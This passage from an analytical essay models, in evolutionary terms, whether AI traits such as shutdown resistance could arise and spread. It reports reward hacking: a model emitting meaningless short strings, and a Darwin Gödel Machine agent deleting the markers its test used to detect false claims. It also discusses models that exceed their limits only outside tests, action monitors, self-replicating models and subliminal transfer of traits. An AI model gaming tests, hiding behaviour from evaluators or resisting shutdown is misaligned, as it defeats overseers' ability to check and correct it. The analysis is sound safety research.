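Longer tasks therefore make behaviours that need several steps more likely to arise. Developers can also remove the valley by rewarding partial success.

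Unrewarded steps can also become more common by accident. When a reward depends only on the final result, the simplest methods reinforce everything in a successful rollout, including steps that contributed nothing. A neutral mutation can spread in the same way if it shares a genome with a useful one.

Sharing parameters between behaviours makes a larger difference. Training on easy problems can raise p for hard problems that the model has never solved, whereas a useful mutation in one gene does not usually make a useful mutation in another more likely. Multiplying two fixed probabilities therefore underestimates how often a trained model will combine two steps if other training makes either step more common.

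### Pretraining raises the probability

Pretraining makes many useful behaviours common enough to sample. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that specifying one token among roughly 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but only about 3 bits once pretraining has made the next token predictable. A particular 20-token passage therefore has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁶ at 16 bits per token and about 10⁻¹⁸ at 3 bits. Many passages also express the same idea, so a behaviour has what population geneticists call a large target size, and its probability is the sum over every wording and sequence of actions that produces it.

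Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning often selects among behaviours the pretrained model already has. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning. An adapter trained to imitate the improved model on 100 randomly chosen problems matched that model's accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. The adapter had less than half a percent as many parameters as the original model. These results do not rule out reinforcement learning creating new abilities, since small parameter changes can have large effects and the tests covered only mathematics.

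The reward itself contains little information. Thinking Machines Lab estimates about one bit per rollout, which comes to 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If a task has only two outcomes and the model succeeds with probability p, the information in the outcome is at most

−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A rollout scored only as pass or fail provides at most one bit of information, and only when the probability of passing, p, is a half. For p = 10⁻⁶ it provides about 0.00002 bits, so ten million rollouts provide only about 210 bits. According to the article from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a reasoning attempt often takes more than 10,000 tokens, and an agent's attempt at a long task may take a million. Pretraining provides up to a few bits per token, so it can provide about a million times as much information for the same amount of computation. In *bits per sample*,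 Dwarkesh gives two causes of this difference. Each sample takes more computation, and for most of the training it contains less information.

Two experiments support the general picture. Thinking Machines Lab found that reinforcement learning on mathematics worked as well when it trained an adapter with about 3 million parameters as when it trained all 8 billion parameters of the model. Tan and colleagues found that supervised training stored about three times as much example-specific information as GRPO at the same accuracy in three-digit addition.

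The estimates are upper limits on how much a model can learn from the rewards, but even a little information can change behaviour in important ways. Raising a behaviour from one in a million to near certainty takes only about 20 bits. If pretraining has already made both obedience and disobedience possible, a single bit can be enough to specify which one to favour. Reinforcement learning could therefore make an existing trait common even at a low information rate, though the low rate is a reason to doubt that it builds complex traits from nothing.

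### Random changes to the parameters

The nearest thing to blind variation in large models comes from evolution strategies, a family of methods that test random changes to the parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they made 30 copies of the model and added different random noise to all the parameters of each copy. They scored every copy on the task and changed the original model by

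(α/N) × the sum of Zₙεₙ.

Here α sets the size of the step, N is 30, εₙ is the noise added to copy n, and Zₙ is that copy's score relative to the average, measured in standard deviations. The model moves towards the noise in copies that scored above average and away from the noise in copies that scored below average.

The noise is blind, but the update differs from natural selection because every copy contributes to the next model, rather than one copy surviving and replacing the others. It is roughly as if 30 parents had a single child that inherited more from the best of them. Useful changes that arise in different copies are therefore not lost to clonal interference.

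Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the method with GRPO, which sampled 30 answers per question, and with PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that some of the models solved.

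| Model and number of parameters | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

A shortage of useful rollouts seems to explain part of the result in the first row. With a success rate of 0.1 percent, 97 percent of groups of 30 rollouts contain no correct answer. Qiu and colleagues suggest that random changes to the parameters may create a better model that can then improve further. A low success rate cannot be the whole explanation, because the smallest Llama model also started below 1 percent but improved under both kinds of reinforcement learning.

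A population of 30 is surprisingly small, given that earlier evolution strategies used 10,000 or more copies for models with at most a few million parameters. Thirty random directions cover almost none of a space with billions of dimensions, so either most of those dimensions must matter little for the task, or many different directions must help. Qiu and colleagues favour the first explanation but did not test it.

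To measure how common helpful changes are, Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to Qwen models of different sizes and measured the share of versions that did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that share rose from 0 percent for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 64 percent for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, it rose from 8 to 60 percent. Changes worth at least 5 percentage points were also more common in larger models. In the yeast populations that Levy and colleagues tracked, only about one cell in a million per generation acquired a mutation worth more than 5 percent. This rate is not directly comparable with the Qwen percentages, which include versions that merely match the original.

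They then used random guessing as a training method. They generated thousands of altered models in a single round, kept the best 50 and chose each answer by a vote among them. This raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K from 79.8 to 87.1 percent. With 2,000 altered models and a cluster of 200 processors, the method reached 70 percent on Countdown in 3.2 minutes. It mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies with the same amount of computation.

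Much of this success came from voting. The single best altered model did considerably worse than the 50 together, and voting also helped the other methods. Some of the improvement was superficial. In an analysis of the GSM8K results, the altered models fixed the format of the answer on 19 percent of the problems and corrected the answer itself on 12.3 percent. Performance levelled off as the number of guesses grew.

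Gan and Isola's explanation reconciles the results with Kruijssen's claim that random mutations usually make a fully trained model worse in a constant environment. Pretraining minimises the average error over many tasks, so the resulting parameters need not be the best for any one of them. Random changes that improved a model on one task often made it worse on others. In a smaller experiment, Gan and Isola trained networks to continue simple curves. Random changes produced useful variants only if the network had trained on several kinds of curve. Untrained networks were too far from good solutions, and networks trained only on straight lines already predicted those lines almost perfectly.

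This kind of variation therefore depends on earlier training by gradient descent. When Gan and Isola applied random guessing to models without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. Pretraining moves a model to a region where useful variants are common, and blind search can then find them within a few thousand attempts.

Gan and Isola suggest that models near the original may also differ in personality, but they measured only performance on tasks such as mathematics, programming and chemistry. No one knows whether variants that resist shutdown are common near the parameters of a large model. If one variant in 1,000 resisted shutdown, a population of 5,000 would contain about five, but selecting for mathematics would favour them only if they also tended to give better answers.

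### Models that propose changes to their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine needs far fewer variants because a language model proposes each change. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one coding agent, made up of a language model whose parameters never changed and a program that let the model run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent examined records of its own failures, proposed an improvement and wrote the new code.

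After 80 rounds, each of which produced one new agent, the share of problems solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a step that compared several attempts before choosing one. They also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting program solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent.

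Eighty variants would be almost useless to a blind process, because random edits to a program usually break it. In another test, the original agent wrote all the changes, and progress soon slowed. This suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements.

The system can also cross fitness valleys because it keeps an archive of every agent that can still edit code. Any of them can become the parent of a new agent, although better agents with few descendants have a higher chance. Selection soon removes the lineage of a harmful mutation, but an inferior agent can stay in the archive indefinitely. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A version of the system without the archive, which always modified the latest working agent, did worse.

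These two dips are weak evidence of real valleys. The researchers tested most agents on no more than 60 SWE-bench problems, so few that chance commonly shifts a score by about six percentage points. The comparison without the archive is better evidence that keeping inferior variants helps, but it is difficult to repeat because a single run took about two weeks and was expensive.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents using a measure of whole branches of the family tree instead of individual agents. An agent with a poor score can therefore be a good choice if its descendants do well.

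### Reward hacking and self-preservation

Training can also reinforce behaviour that nobody wanted. In reward hacking, a model scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, rewarding it only for how close each answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one. Under GRPO, the model sometimes produced a few meaningless symbols, which were short enough to score well.

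This hack has a large target size, because almost any short string earns a good score. It also needs only one step, so the model can find it by chance during ordinary sampling. A large enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour prevented it.

The researchers saw no reward hacking with evolution strategies, even without the penalty. They think this is because evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of similar models, and a model that has found a hack is often surrounded by models that score badly. But they ran each of their two best settings only four times. If one run in five led to a hack, there would still be about a 17 percent chance of seeing none in eight runs.

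Another example is the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers its test used to detect false claims. A directed process found this hack in few attempts, as Lo and Zhao's model of a misspecified evaluator would predict. Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour in their main experiments, where the agents' changes mostly concerned coding.

Both hacks show that training can reinforce an unintended trait that raises the reward, but neither is a form of self-preservation. Giving meaningless answers does not make a model harder to shut down, and removing a marker protects only the model's score. Self-preservation has to meet further conditions before it can spread in this way.

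Training can directly reinforce resistance to shutdown only if some rollouts include an interruption and resisting it improves the score. Otherwise, resistance can spread only as a side effect of other training. Suppose 1 percent of ten million rollouts include an interruption, and the model initially resists in one of every 10,000 of those. It will then resist about ten times during the run, which is enough for training to reinforce the behaviour if those rollouts score well. Pretraining on stories and discussions of machines that resist shutdown could make the initial rate higher.

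Training seldom creates rare forms of self-preservation, and the same limit can leave them in place when developers try to remove them. A penalty, like a reward, affects only behaviour that the model samples. If resistance occurs once in a billion rollouts, it has a 99 percent chance of never appearing in a run of ten million, in which case the penalty has no direct effect.

In one respect, the Darwin Gödel Machine selects for the ability to persist. It discards every new agent that can no longer edit code, so every agent in the archive can produce descendants. The researchers imposed this requirement themselves, and it does not favour agents that are harder for people to stop.

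## Does deployment filtering supply the population?

Selection among AI models continues after training. Developers decide which models to release, users decide which to keep using, other developers copy some and build on them, and regulators may order a company to withdraw one. Together, these choices make up deployment filtering. They act on whole models, so they could favour a trait that no training reward affected, such as being difficult to replace. How much filtering can change the models in use depends on how many different models people choose among and how many successive rounds of choosing there are.

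### Copies and variants

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Running copies of one model count as one variant, so if these 30,000 agents ran five models, selection would have only five variants to act on. The selective advantage below which drift matters more than selection, 1/N, would then be 20 percent instead of 0.003 percent. The agents may have different instructions or notes, but those differences are heritable only if later agents copy them.

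Running more copies of a model makes it more likely that a rare behaviour will occur somewhere. Anthropic's monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked more than 20,000 decisions, about one in 47,000. Blocking an action doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model is just as likely to attempt it again. The monitor contributes to selection only if Anthropic uses its records to train or choose a later model.

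Lists of models can also overstate the number of variants. The research organisation Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.6 several times, with different limits on how long the model may reason, but all these entries are for the same variant.

### Frontier models

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines more than 50 tests into one measure of ability. It covers 168 models released between January 2023 and the middle of 2026, or just under one a week. At that rate, someone choosing among the past five months' releases has about 20 models to consider.

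In a pool of 20, the 1/N threshold is 5 percent. By Kimura's formula, a trait with a 1 percent advantage is only 1.2 times as likely to take over the pool as a neutral one, while a trait with a 50 percent advantage is about 13 times as likely.

The number of generations is harder to estimate. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The lead then changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change, even one within the margin of error. A change of lead is also not necessarily a new generation, since the new leader may come from a different company, as when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4.

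Release dates within one company are a better guide to generation time. According to Epoch's list, OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 between August 2025 and April 2026, on average 65 days apart. Anthropic released six versions of Claude Opus 4 between May 2025 and May 2026, on average 74 days apart. That is five or six generations a year, compared with about 140 for HIV and more than 2,400 for the bacteria in Lenski's experiment. Even this count assumes that each version inherits something from the one before, such as parameters, training data or code.

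At five generations a year, a trait with a 50 percent advantage takes about a year and a half to spread from one model in 20 to half the pool, and a trait with a 5 percent advantage takes about 12 years. But the trait must first arise. If one new model in a million had it, and each generation replaced all 20 models, the average wait for a variant that goes on to take over the pool would be about 16,000 years, even with the 50 percent advantage. Blind selection among frontier models can therefore do little to spread a trait unless training already produces it fairly often.

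### Open models

Many more variants exist among open models, which anyone can download and modify. Most developers share them on the website Hugging Face. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reported more than 300,000 models there in August 2023. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million.

The family trees link each new model to the parent model its developers recorded. One tree begins with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model has 18 children. Thirteen are quantizations, which store the same parameters less precisely and are therefore close to copies. The other five are fine-tuned models, and only two of them have children.

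Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by treating each model's descriptive labels, such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. They used three measures of text similarity to compare the labels of related models, as well as their longer descriptions, called model cards. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. However, two fine-tuned models with the same parent were more alike than either was like the parent. Random mutation would make them less alike, because each child would depart from the parent in its own way. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation among these models is fast and directed.

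They define the mutation rate for a trait as the share of labels that parent and child do not have in common. The licence changed in 15 percent of 320,065 parent–child pairs, and the rate for tasks was 23 percent. Several traits changed in a consistent direction:

- Licences moved from restrictive terms towards permissive ones, or towards terms that require later versions to stay open. One ordering of the 20 commonest licences accounts for 84 percent of the changes.
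- Lists of supported languages became shorter and moved towards English.
- Model cards became about half as long from parent to child, and about 30 percent of derived models had cards with wording that indicates automatic generation.
- Tasks moved from basic processing of text or speech towards generating and classifying content. One ordering accounts for 95 percent of the changes.

Laufer and colleagues call these one-way changes drifts, although drift in population genetics is random. They suggest that market demand and developers' habits cause the changes. That is plausible, but a consistent change from parent to child is not evidence of selection. If every developer made the same edit, for example because software filled in a standard description, the trait would change throughout the population even if all models left equally many descendants. Evidence of selection would be a finding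 that models with a certain trait have more descendants than models without it.

The traits in the study are also labels, which can change while a model's behaviour stays the same. The licences still show that people can easily drop an inherited trait they don't want, even when the rules require them to keep it. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the same agreement, but many derived models carry licences without that term.

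### An effective population of about 150

The family trees can also be used to estimate an effective population size. In an idealised population of N individuals, two offspring have the same parent with probability 1/N. Laufer and colleagues count 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, and about 120 million pairs of siblings. Two of these fine-tuned models chosen at random therefore share a parent with a probability of about 1/152, so the effective population size is about 150.

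This estimate is rough because it combines several years and many kinds of model, but it still shows how unequal reproduction is. The 1/N threshold for a population of 150 is an advantage of about 0.7 percent, over 10,000 times higher than the threshold for 1.86 million models. A popular parent also passes on traits that had nothing to do with its popularity. If a model that was widely used for its coding ability also happened to resist shutdown, thousands of descendants might inherit that resistance.

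Most lineages are also short. Only 21 percent of the fine-tuned models have a recorded grandparent and 6 percent a recorded great-grandparent, although the deepest trees reach nearly 40 generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with two or more rounds of modification received only 7 percent of Hugging Face downloads. Some lineages are longer than they appear, because developers do not always record a parent. But open models mostly provide many variants at once, followed by few rounds of selection and modification.

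### Sorting variants and building traits

A single round of filtering can make an existing trait more common, but a trait that needs several new changes takes many generations to build.

Suppose 1 percent of variants carry some trait. A pool of 20 variants includes at least one carrier with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent. In the other 82 percent of cases, no variant has the trait, so filtering cannot make it more common. A large pool almost certainly includes carriers. If they pass each filter 1.5 times as often as other variants, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows 1.5-fold with each filter. After ten filters, the ratio has grown 58-fold, and the carriers' share has risen from 1 percent to about 37 percent.

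| Number of filters | Carriers pass 1.5 times as often | The same, but 15 percent of carriers' descendants lose the trait | Carriers pass 1.05 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 3% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 37% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 97% | 39% | 2.6% |

The second column of results uses a loss rate close to the rate at which licences change on Hugging Face. If more than a third of carriers' descendants lost the trait at each step, the trait would become rarer even though the filter favoured it.

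The 37 percent figure also requires every filter to favour the trait, but the standards for judging models keep changing. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that Epoch AI had begun tracking 13 more tests, seven of which feed into its index. If half the filters favoured carriers by a factor of 1.5 and the other half disfavoured them by the same factor, their share would return to 1 percent.

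Filtering also uses up variants. Suppose 1 percent of a pool of a million variants carry a trait, and carriers pass each filter 60 percent of the time while others pass 40 percent of the time. After ten filters, about 164 variants remain, of which 60 carry the trait. A pool of 1,000 would usually have no survivors. For selection to continue, someone must copy or modify the survivors between filters, and the trait must persist through those changes.

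New variation matters even more when a trait has several parts. Suppose a trait needs three changes, each occurring independently in 1 percent of new models. About one in 50,000 pools of 20 models would contain a model with all three. If each change helps by itself and developers always build on the best model, the lineage can accumulate them one at a time. Each takes about five and a half generations to appear, so all three take about three years at the pace of frontier releases. If each change occurs in one model in 10,000 instead, the process takes about 300 years. If the changes help only in combination, the population again has to cross a fitness valley or plateau.

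### A simulation of repeated testing

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) modelled repeated filtering through tests of alignment, the degree to which a model behaves as its evaluators want. Each simulated model holds a fixed number of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment signal, which determines how well it does on the test, and a true value, which is the good or harm it does in use. A harmful belief with a positive signal counts as deceptive, although nothing in the simulation intends to deceive.

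The quality of the test depends on the correlation ρ between signal and value. If both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

This is 25 percent when the test is uninformative (ρ = 0), about 10 percent when ρ = 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect (ρ = 1).

Models then reproduce in proportion to e^(βF), where F is a model's test score and β is the strength of selection. With β = 15, the highest value in most of the comparisons, a model that scores 0.1 higher leaves about 4.5 times as many offspring. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

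In the simplest version, offspring are exact copies, so selection can only sort the beliefs that exist at the start. The deceptive share ended at 35 percent on average with an uninformative test and fell to zero with a perfect one. Stronger selection made the population settle faster but hardly changed the result.

Mutation allowed much higher test scores. In a later version, offspring could swap some of their beliefs for new ones, and the final test score at β = 15 rose from 0.70 to 0.96. The models did not become more beneficial, however, because the test did not measure how beneficial they were. Their average true value was slightly negative under weak selection and a little lower under strong selection.

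Eicher drew beliefs from three groups, one beneficial, one roughly neutral and one harmful, with the same average signal for the beneficial and harmful groups. Only 10 percent of beliefs came from the harmful group, but 32 percent of the final beliefs were deceptive. This result is less alarming than it looks, partly because the two figures measure different things. Some beliefs in the neutral group also do harm and have a positive signal, so the deceptive share started above 10 percent. Selection also removes low-scoring beliefs, most of them neutral, which raises the share of both other groups.

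Eicher also tested ways for evaluators to respond. Gradually improving the correlation between signal and value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. On its own, updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced the models' true value. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value. Test scores stayed about the same, although Eicher concludes that all three outcomes improved significantly. Eicher did not test any two of the three changes together, so the cause of the combined benefit is unclear.

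The simulation assumes that beliefs act independently, that every evaluator uses the same standard, and that evaluators become better at detecting harm, but it does not model how they improve. It can help work out what follows if harmful traits score well on tests, but it provides no evidence about how often they do in real models.

### When a filter removes a trait

Developers can also filter directly against a dangerous trait. If a company shelves a model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, that model cannot spread among users, whatever its commercial advantages. The comparison with domestication emphasises this kind of control over reproduction.

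Even after a company shelves a model for an unwanted trait, the next version may inherit that trait if engineers start from the same parameters or train it on the shelved model's outputs. To remove the trait, the company must either abandon the model's lineage or correct the trait before building on the model.

The result also depends on which forms of the trait the test detects. Suppose a company has 1,000 variants, of which 900 stay within their limits, 90 exceed them openly, and ten exceed them only outside tests. If the test screens out 90 percent of the open cases and none of the hidden ones, 919 variants remain. The trait's share of the population falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent, but the hidden form's share of the cases rises from 10 percent to about 53 percent.

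There are still 90 safe variants for each hidden one, so the hidden variants have not gained on the safe ones. They gain only if they pass more often than safe variants or if people prefer them for some other reason. If the test wrongly rejects 5 percent of safe variants and never rejects a hidden one, the ratio of hidden to safe variants rises by about 5 percent per filter. Hidden variants would then need about 88 filters, or nearly 18 years at five releases a year, to become as common as safe ones. In a pool of 20, drift would affect the outcome about as much as this advantage.

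A developer can favour such variants much faster by testing many candidates before a single release. Suppose every candidate has the trait and the test misses it 10 percent of the time, independently for each. With 20 candidates, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one passes. Releasing that candidate selects for passing the test without making the trait less common. A new test with the same miss rate has a 90 percent chance of catching the trait if the two tests miss different cases. Repeating the old test may add nothing, because the candidate has already passed it.

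## Does copying from model to model supply generations?

If each frontier release counts as a generation, a company's models go through five or six generations a year. They could go through many more if models produced their own descendants, or passed heritable text to one another, without waiting for a release. For selection to build a new trait this way, the copies must differ slightly from the original and be able to make copies themselves.

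The single-author preprint *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares five ways a language model could reproduce. The table adds a sixth, short texts that agents pass to one another. "Weights" and "parameters" mean the same thing.

| How a model leaves descendants | What they inherit | Where variation comes from | Cost of a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the weights | All the weights | There is none | Copying a file |
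| A program that trains a new model to write out the same program | The program | Errors in writing it out | Training a small model |
| Copy of the weights with random changes | The weights | The random changes | Copying a file |
| Distillation | Part of what the parent knows | Sampling errors | Billions of tokens and days of computing, even for a small model |
| Copy of the weights, then fine-tuning | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | One fine-tuning run |
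| Text passed between agents | The text | The agents' edits | One conversation |

Exact copies are easy to make, but they all count as one variant, so selection has no differences to act on. Copying could spread a trait the model already had, but the descendants would not get any better at surviving.

### Tiny models that train their own offspring

In Hintze's first experiments, the genome is a short program that builds a new model and trains it to write out the program's own text. The software running the experiment then prompts the new model, and whatever the model writes becomes the program for the next generation. The model chooses each character partly at random, so it sometimes makes errors, which are the mutations.

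The first program was 1,791 characters long and trained a model with about 1.2 million weights. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, about the same proportion as for HIV. The other 17 all had fatal mutations, because almost any change breaks a program this short. Hintze then added about 1,000 characters of comments, which computers ignore. A harmless mutation arose in the comments, and all 20 of the mutant's children inherited it.

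Hintze started again with a deliberately poor copier to test whether selection could improve copying. The copier calculated its settings, such as the size of the model, from 48 lines of simple arithmetic, in which a mutation could change a setting without breaking the program. The population could hold 100 members. Each had a fixed amount of computation for training and producing offspring, so members that used less computation to train and copied accurately left more working descendants.

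Copy fidelity, the share of offspring that are exact copies, rose from 5.5 to 92 percent in 16 generations. Two mutations account for the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two lines of settings. The first made the model slightly larger, and the second made it learn faster. All 88 working members of the last generation had both mutations in their ancestry.

Selection worked this quickly because the ancestor was easy to improve. On average it left only about 1.3 exact copies among 24 offspring, whereas the first mutant left 12 among 21, a ninefold advantage. Mutations were also extremely common. Only 5.5 percent of the ancestor's copies were exact, which means about 2.9 errors per copy if errors occur independently. The high error rate was also dangerous, and only 7 to 12 of the 100 members could reproduce in generations 1 to 3. The result comes from one population, and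 the only trait that improved was copying itself.

In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how fast they replicated. One mutant barely trained its model, which made it so fast that it filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

Hintze also followed single lineages, choosing among a few offspring at each step. In one lineage, 64 letters controlled a player in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The player's score rose from 47.5 to 100 percent in 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. The program in this lineage varied the 64 letters on purpose and left the rest of its text unchanged.

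Anything not under selection decayed. A second lineage carried 100 facts, and 26 of them had mutated after 300 steps. A third carried a story, which lost its title and two-fifths of its length. Self-preservation would presumably decay the same way in such a lineage, unless it helped the models leave descendants.

### Copies with mutated weights

Randomly changing a copy of the weights avoids the computation that training requires. Hintze tested this with a model of 10,761 weights. The model wrote out a program that copied the weights, altered a few at random and saved the result. The same text contained the letters that controlled the block-catching player, and models with better players had more offspring.

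Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Each child had about one altered weight on average at the highest rate, and about one child in 30 had an altered weight at the lowest. The ancestor's player handled 50 percent of the blocks correctly. At the end, the working models averaged only 57 to 60 percent, depending on the mutation rate, and the best population reached 77 percent.

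Many populations did not last that long. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 died out, and at the next highest, 12 did. The cause was mutational meltdown, which also threatens small asexual populations of organisms.

Mutation stopped in another 12 populations at the highest rate, each time because a mutation had turned most of the instruction for altering the weights into a comment. Carriers had only exact copies as children, so none of their children had a fatal mutation, and the carriers took over. Selection also favors accurate copying in organisms, but they never reach an error rate of zero, whereas a program can, and its lineage then stops evolving. When Hintze ran 80 further populations in which exact copies could not reproduce, all 80 died out.

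A population that lasted 5,000 generations produced half a million offspring without finding a perfect player. The lineage that varied only the 64 letters found one after about 2,100 offspring. The two experiments differ in several ways, but Hintze's main explanation is convincing. The copying program took up 1,430 of the text's 2,030 characters, so most random changes that had any effect damaged the program.

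Large models may tolerate random changes better, since Gan and Isola found that random noise was less likely to make larger models worse. Hintze's tiny models had memorised a single text and lacked that tolerance. His results show that easily produced generations are not enough for adaptation, but little can be inferred from them about how quickly a large model would break down.

### Teaching a child what its parent knows

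A larger model contains far more information than it could write out in one program, so its child has to learn from samples of its output. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained language models, with 0.6 billion parameters. The child started with random weights and learned to match the probabilities its parent assigned to each next token in text the parent had generated. It also trained at intervals on the program that directs the whole process.

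After 2 billion tokens, the child copied the program well. Of 16 offspring programs, 13 worked and 11 were exact copies. It had learned much less of what its parent knew. Hintze measured this in two ways:

- On seven standard benchmarks, the child recovered 36 percent of its parent's margin over random guessing.
- On 100 factual questions, the child answered 28 correctly and the parent 79. The child did best on the facts its parent was surest of.

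This took about two days on an H200, a data-centre processor, or three days on a consumer graphics card. The parent's original training used about 36 trillion tokens, 18,000 times as many.

More training would help with facts more than with the benchmarks. Hintze estimates that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would answer about 57 of the questions, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters as many as its parent. His best fit for the benchmarks levels off at about 41 percent of the parent's margin, although a straight line fits the data equally well.

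Training one such child would take 10 to 16 days. A population of 100 would take about four and a half years on one consumer card, and Hintze concludes that evolving good copies this way is currently infeasible. That is true for a hobbyist, but a large company could afford dozens of generations a year with a model this small. At the rental prices Hintze cites, training 100 children would cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000, and 100 H200s in parallel would finish a generation in about ten days.

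The greater obstacle is the loss of ability at each step. If every child recovered 36 percent of its parent's benchmark margin, about 13 percent would remain after two generations and 5 percent after three. Hintze measured abilities only in the first generation, so the figures for later generations are extrapolations. One child's program trained a grandchild, but on only 100 million tokens, and the grandchild had no working offspring.

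Qwen3-0.6B also could not have written the program. Hintze asked other language models to write a self-replicating program for a tiny model. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two open models with about 30 billion parameters, but none of the 18 smaller models he ran on his own computers did. The smallest model to succeed was 45 times as large as Qwen3-0.6B. A model that can write such a program therefore takes much more computation to reproduce by teaching.

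Another reason for caution is that a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code and ran all the experiments, though Hintze checked the results.

Copying the weights and then fine-tuning the copy would avoid most of these problems. The copy would start with everything its parent had learned, and fine-tuning is less likely than random changes to break it. In Hintze's version, each model would also inherit a set of training texts, change it and pass it on. He did not test this, and he knows of nobody who has combined inheritance, mutation and selection of the texts. The nearest real examples are the family trees of models on Hugging Face, where people choose the training data.

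If the model chose its own training texts, the variation would be directed. Hintze calls this Lamarckian self-modification. Such a lineage could change quickly, but mostly towards the model's existing goals.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transmit traits that nobody can see in the training data. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their experiment, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they instructed a teacher model to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answered enthusiastically about cats.

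The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in some open models. Cloud and colleagues reported that it generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. It may also depend on the training method, since the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model through a small adapter.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that training a student model on a teacher's number sequences can also make related traits more likely in the student, and that these traits form clusters. The student may therefore inherit a neighbouring trait instead of the teacher's own.

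Subliminal learning makes it harder to remove a trait from a lineage. A company might shelve a model for resisting shutdown, then train a successor from the same base on its outputs. Reading those outputs may not reveal whether they carry the trait. No experiment described here tested resistance to shutdown, and a preference for an animal is much simpler. Traits also usually wouldn't pass between companies, because the two models need a shared base. In every case, the teacher already had the trait, so subliminal learning explains how a trait could persist but not how it first arose.

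### Model collapse

A long chain of models that learn only from one another loses variation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance when successive models train on more and more AI-generated data. Collapse typically appears within a few generations if developers add too little fresh human data.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that rare outputs disappear first because each model samples them less often and its successor trains on fewer examples. If one document in a million is of a certain kind, a sample of a million documents has a 37 percent chance of containing none. The loss resembles genetic drift. A model that fits a bell curve to n random samples from its predecessor loses an average of 1/n of the variance. Drift removes the same fraction of variation each generation from a population of n individuals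 with one copy of each gene.

With millions of samples, this loss alone would be negligible. The 2026 review names limits on what the model can represent and imperfections in training as further sources of error. Sampling can also be biased toward typical outputs, which in a simple model in *ForTIFAI* (2025) multiplies the variance by a constant factor λ in each round, leaving a share of λᵗ after t rounds. If λ is 0.9, 35 percent is left after ten rounds. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that the diversity of generated images also falls rapidly, and cites work in which performance declined even when only a small part of the data was synthetic.

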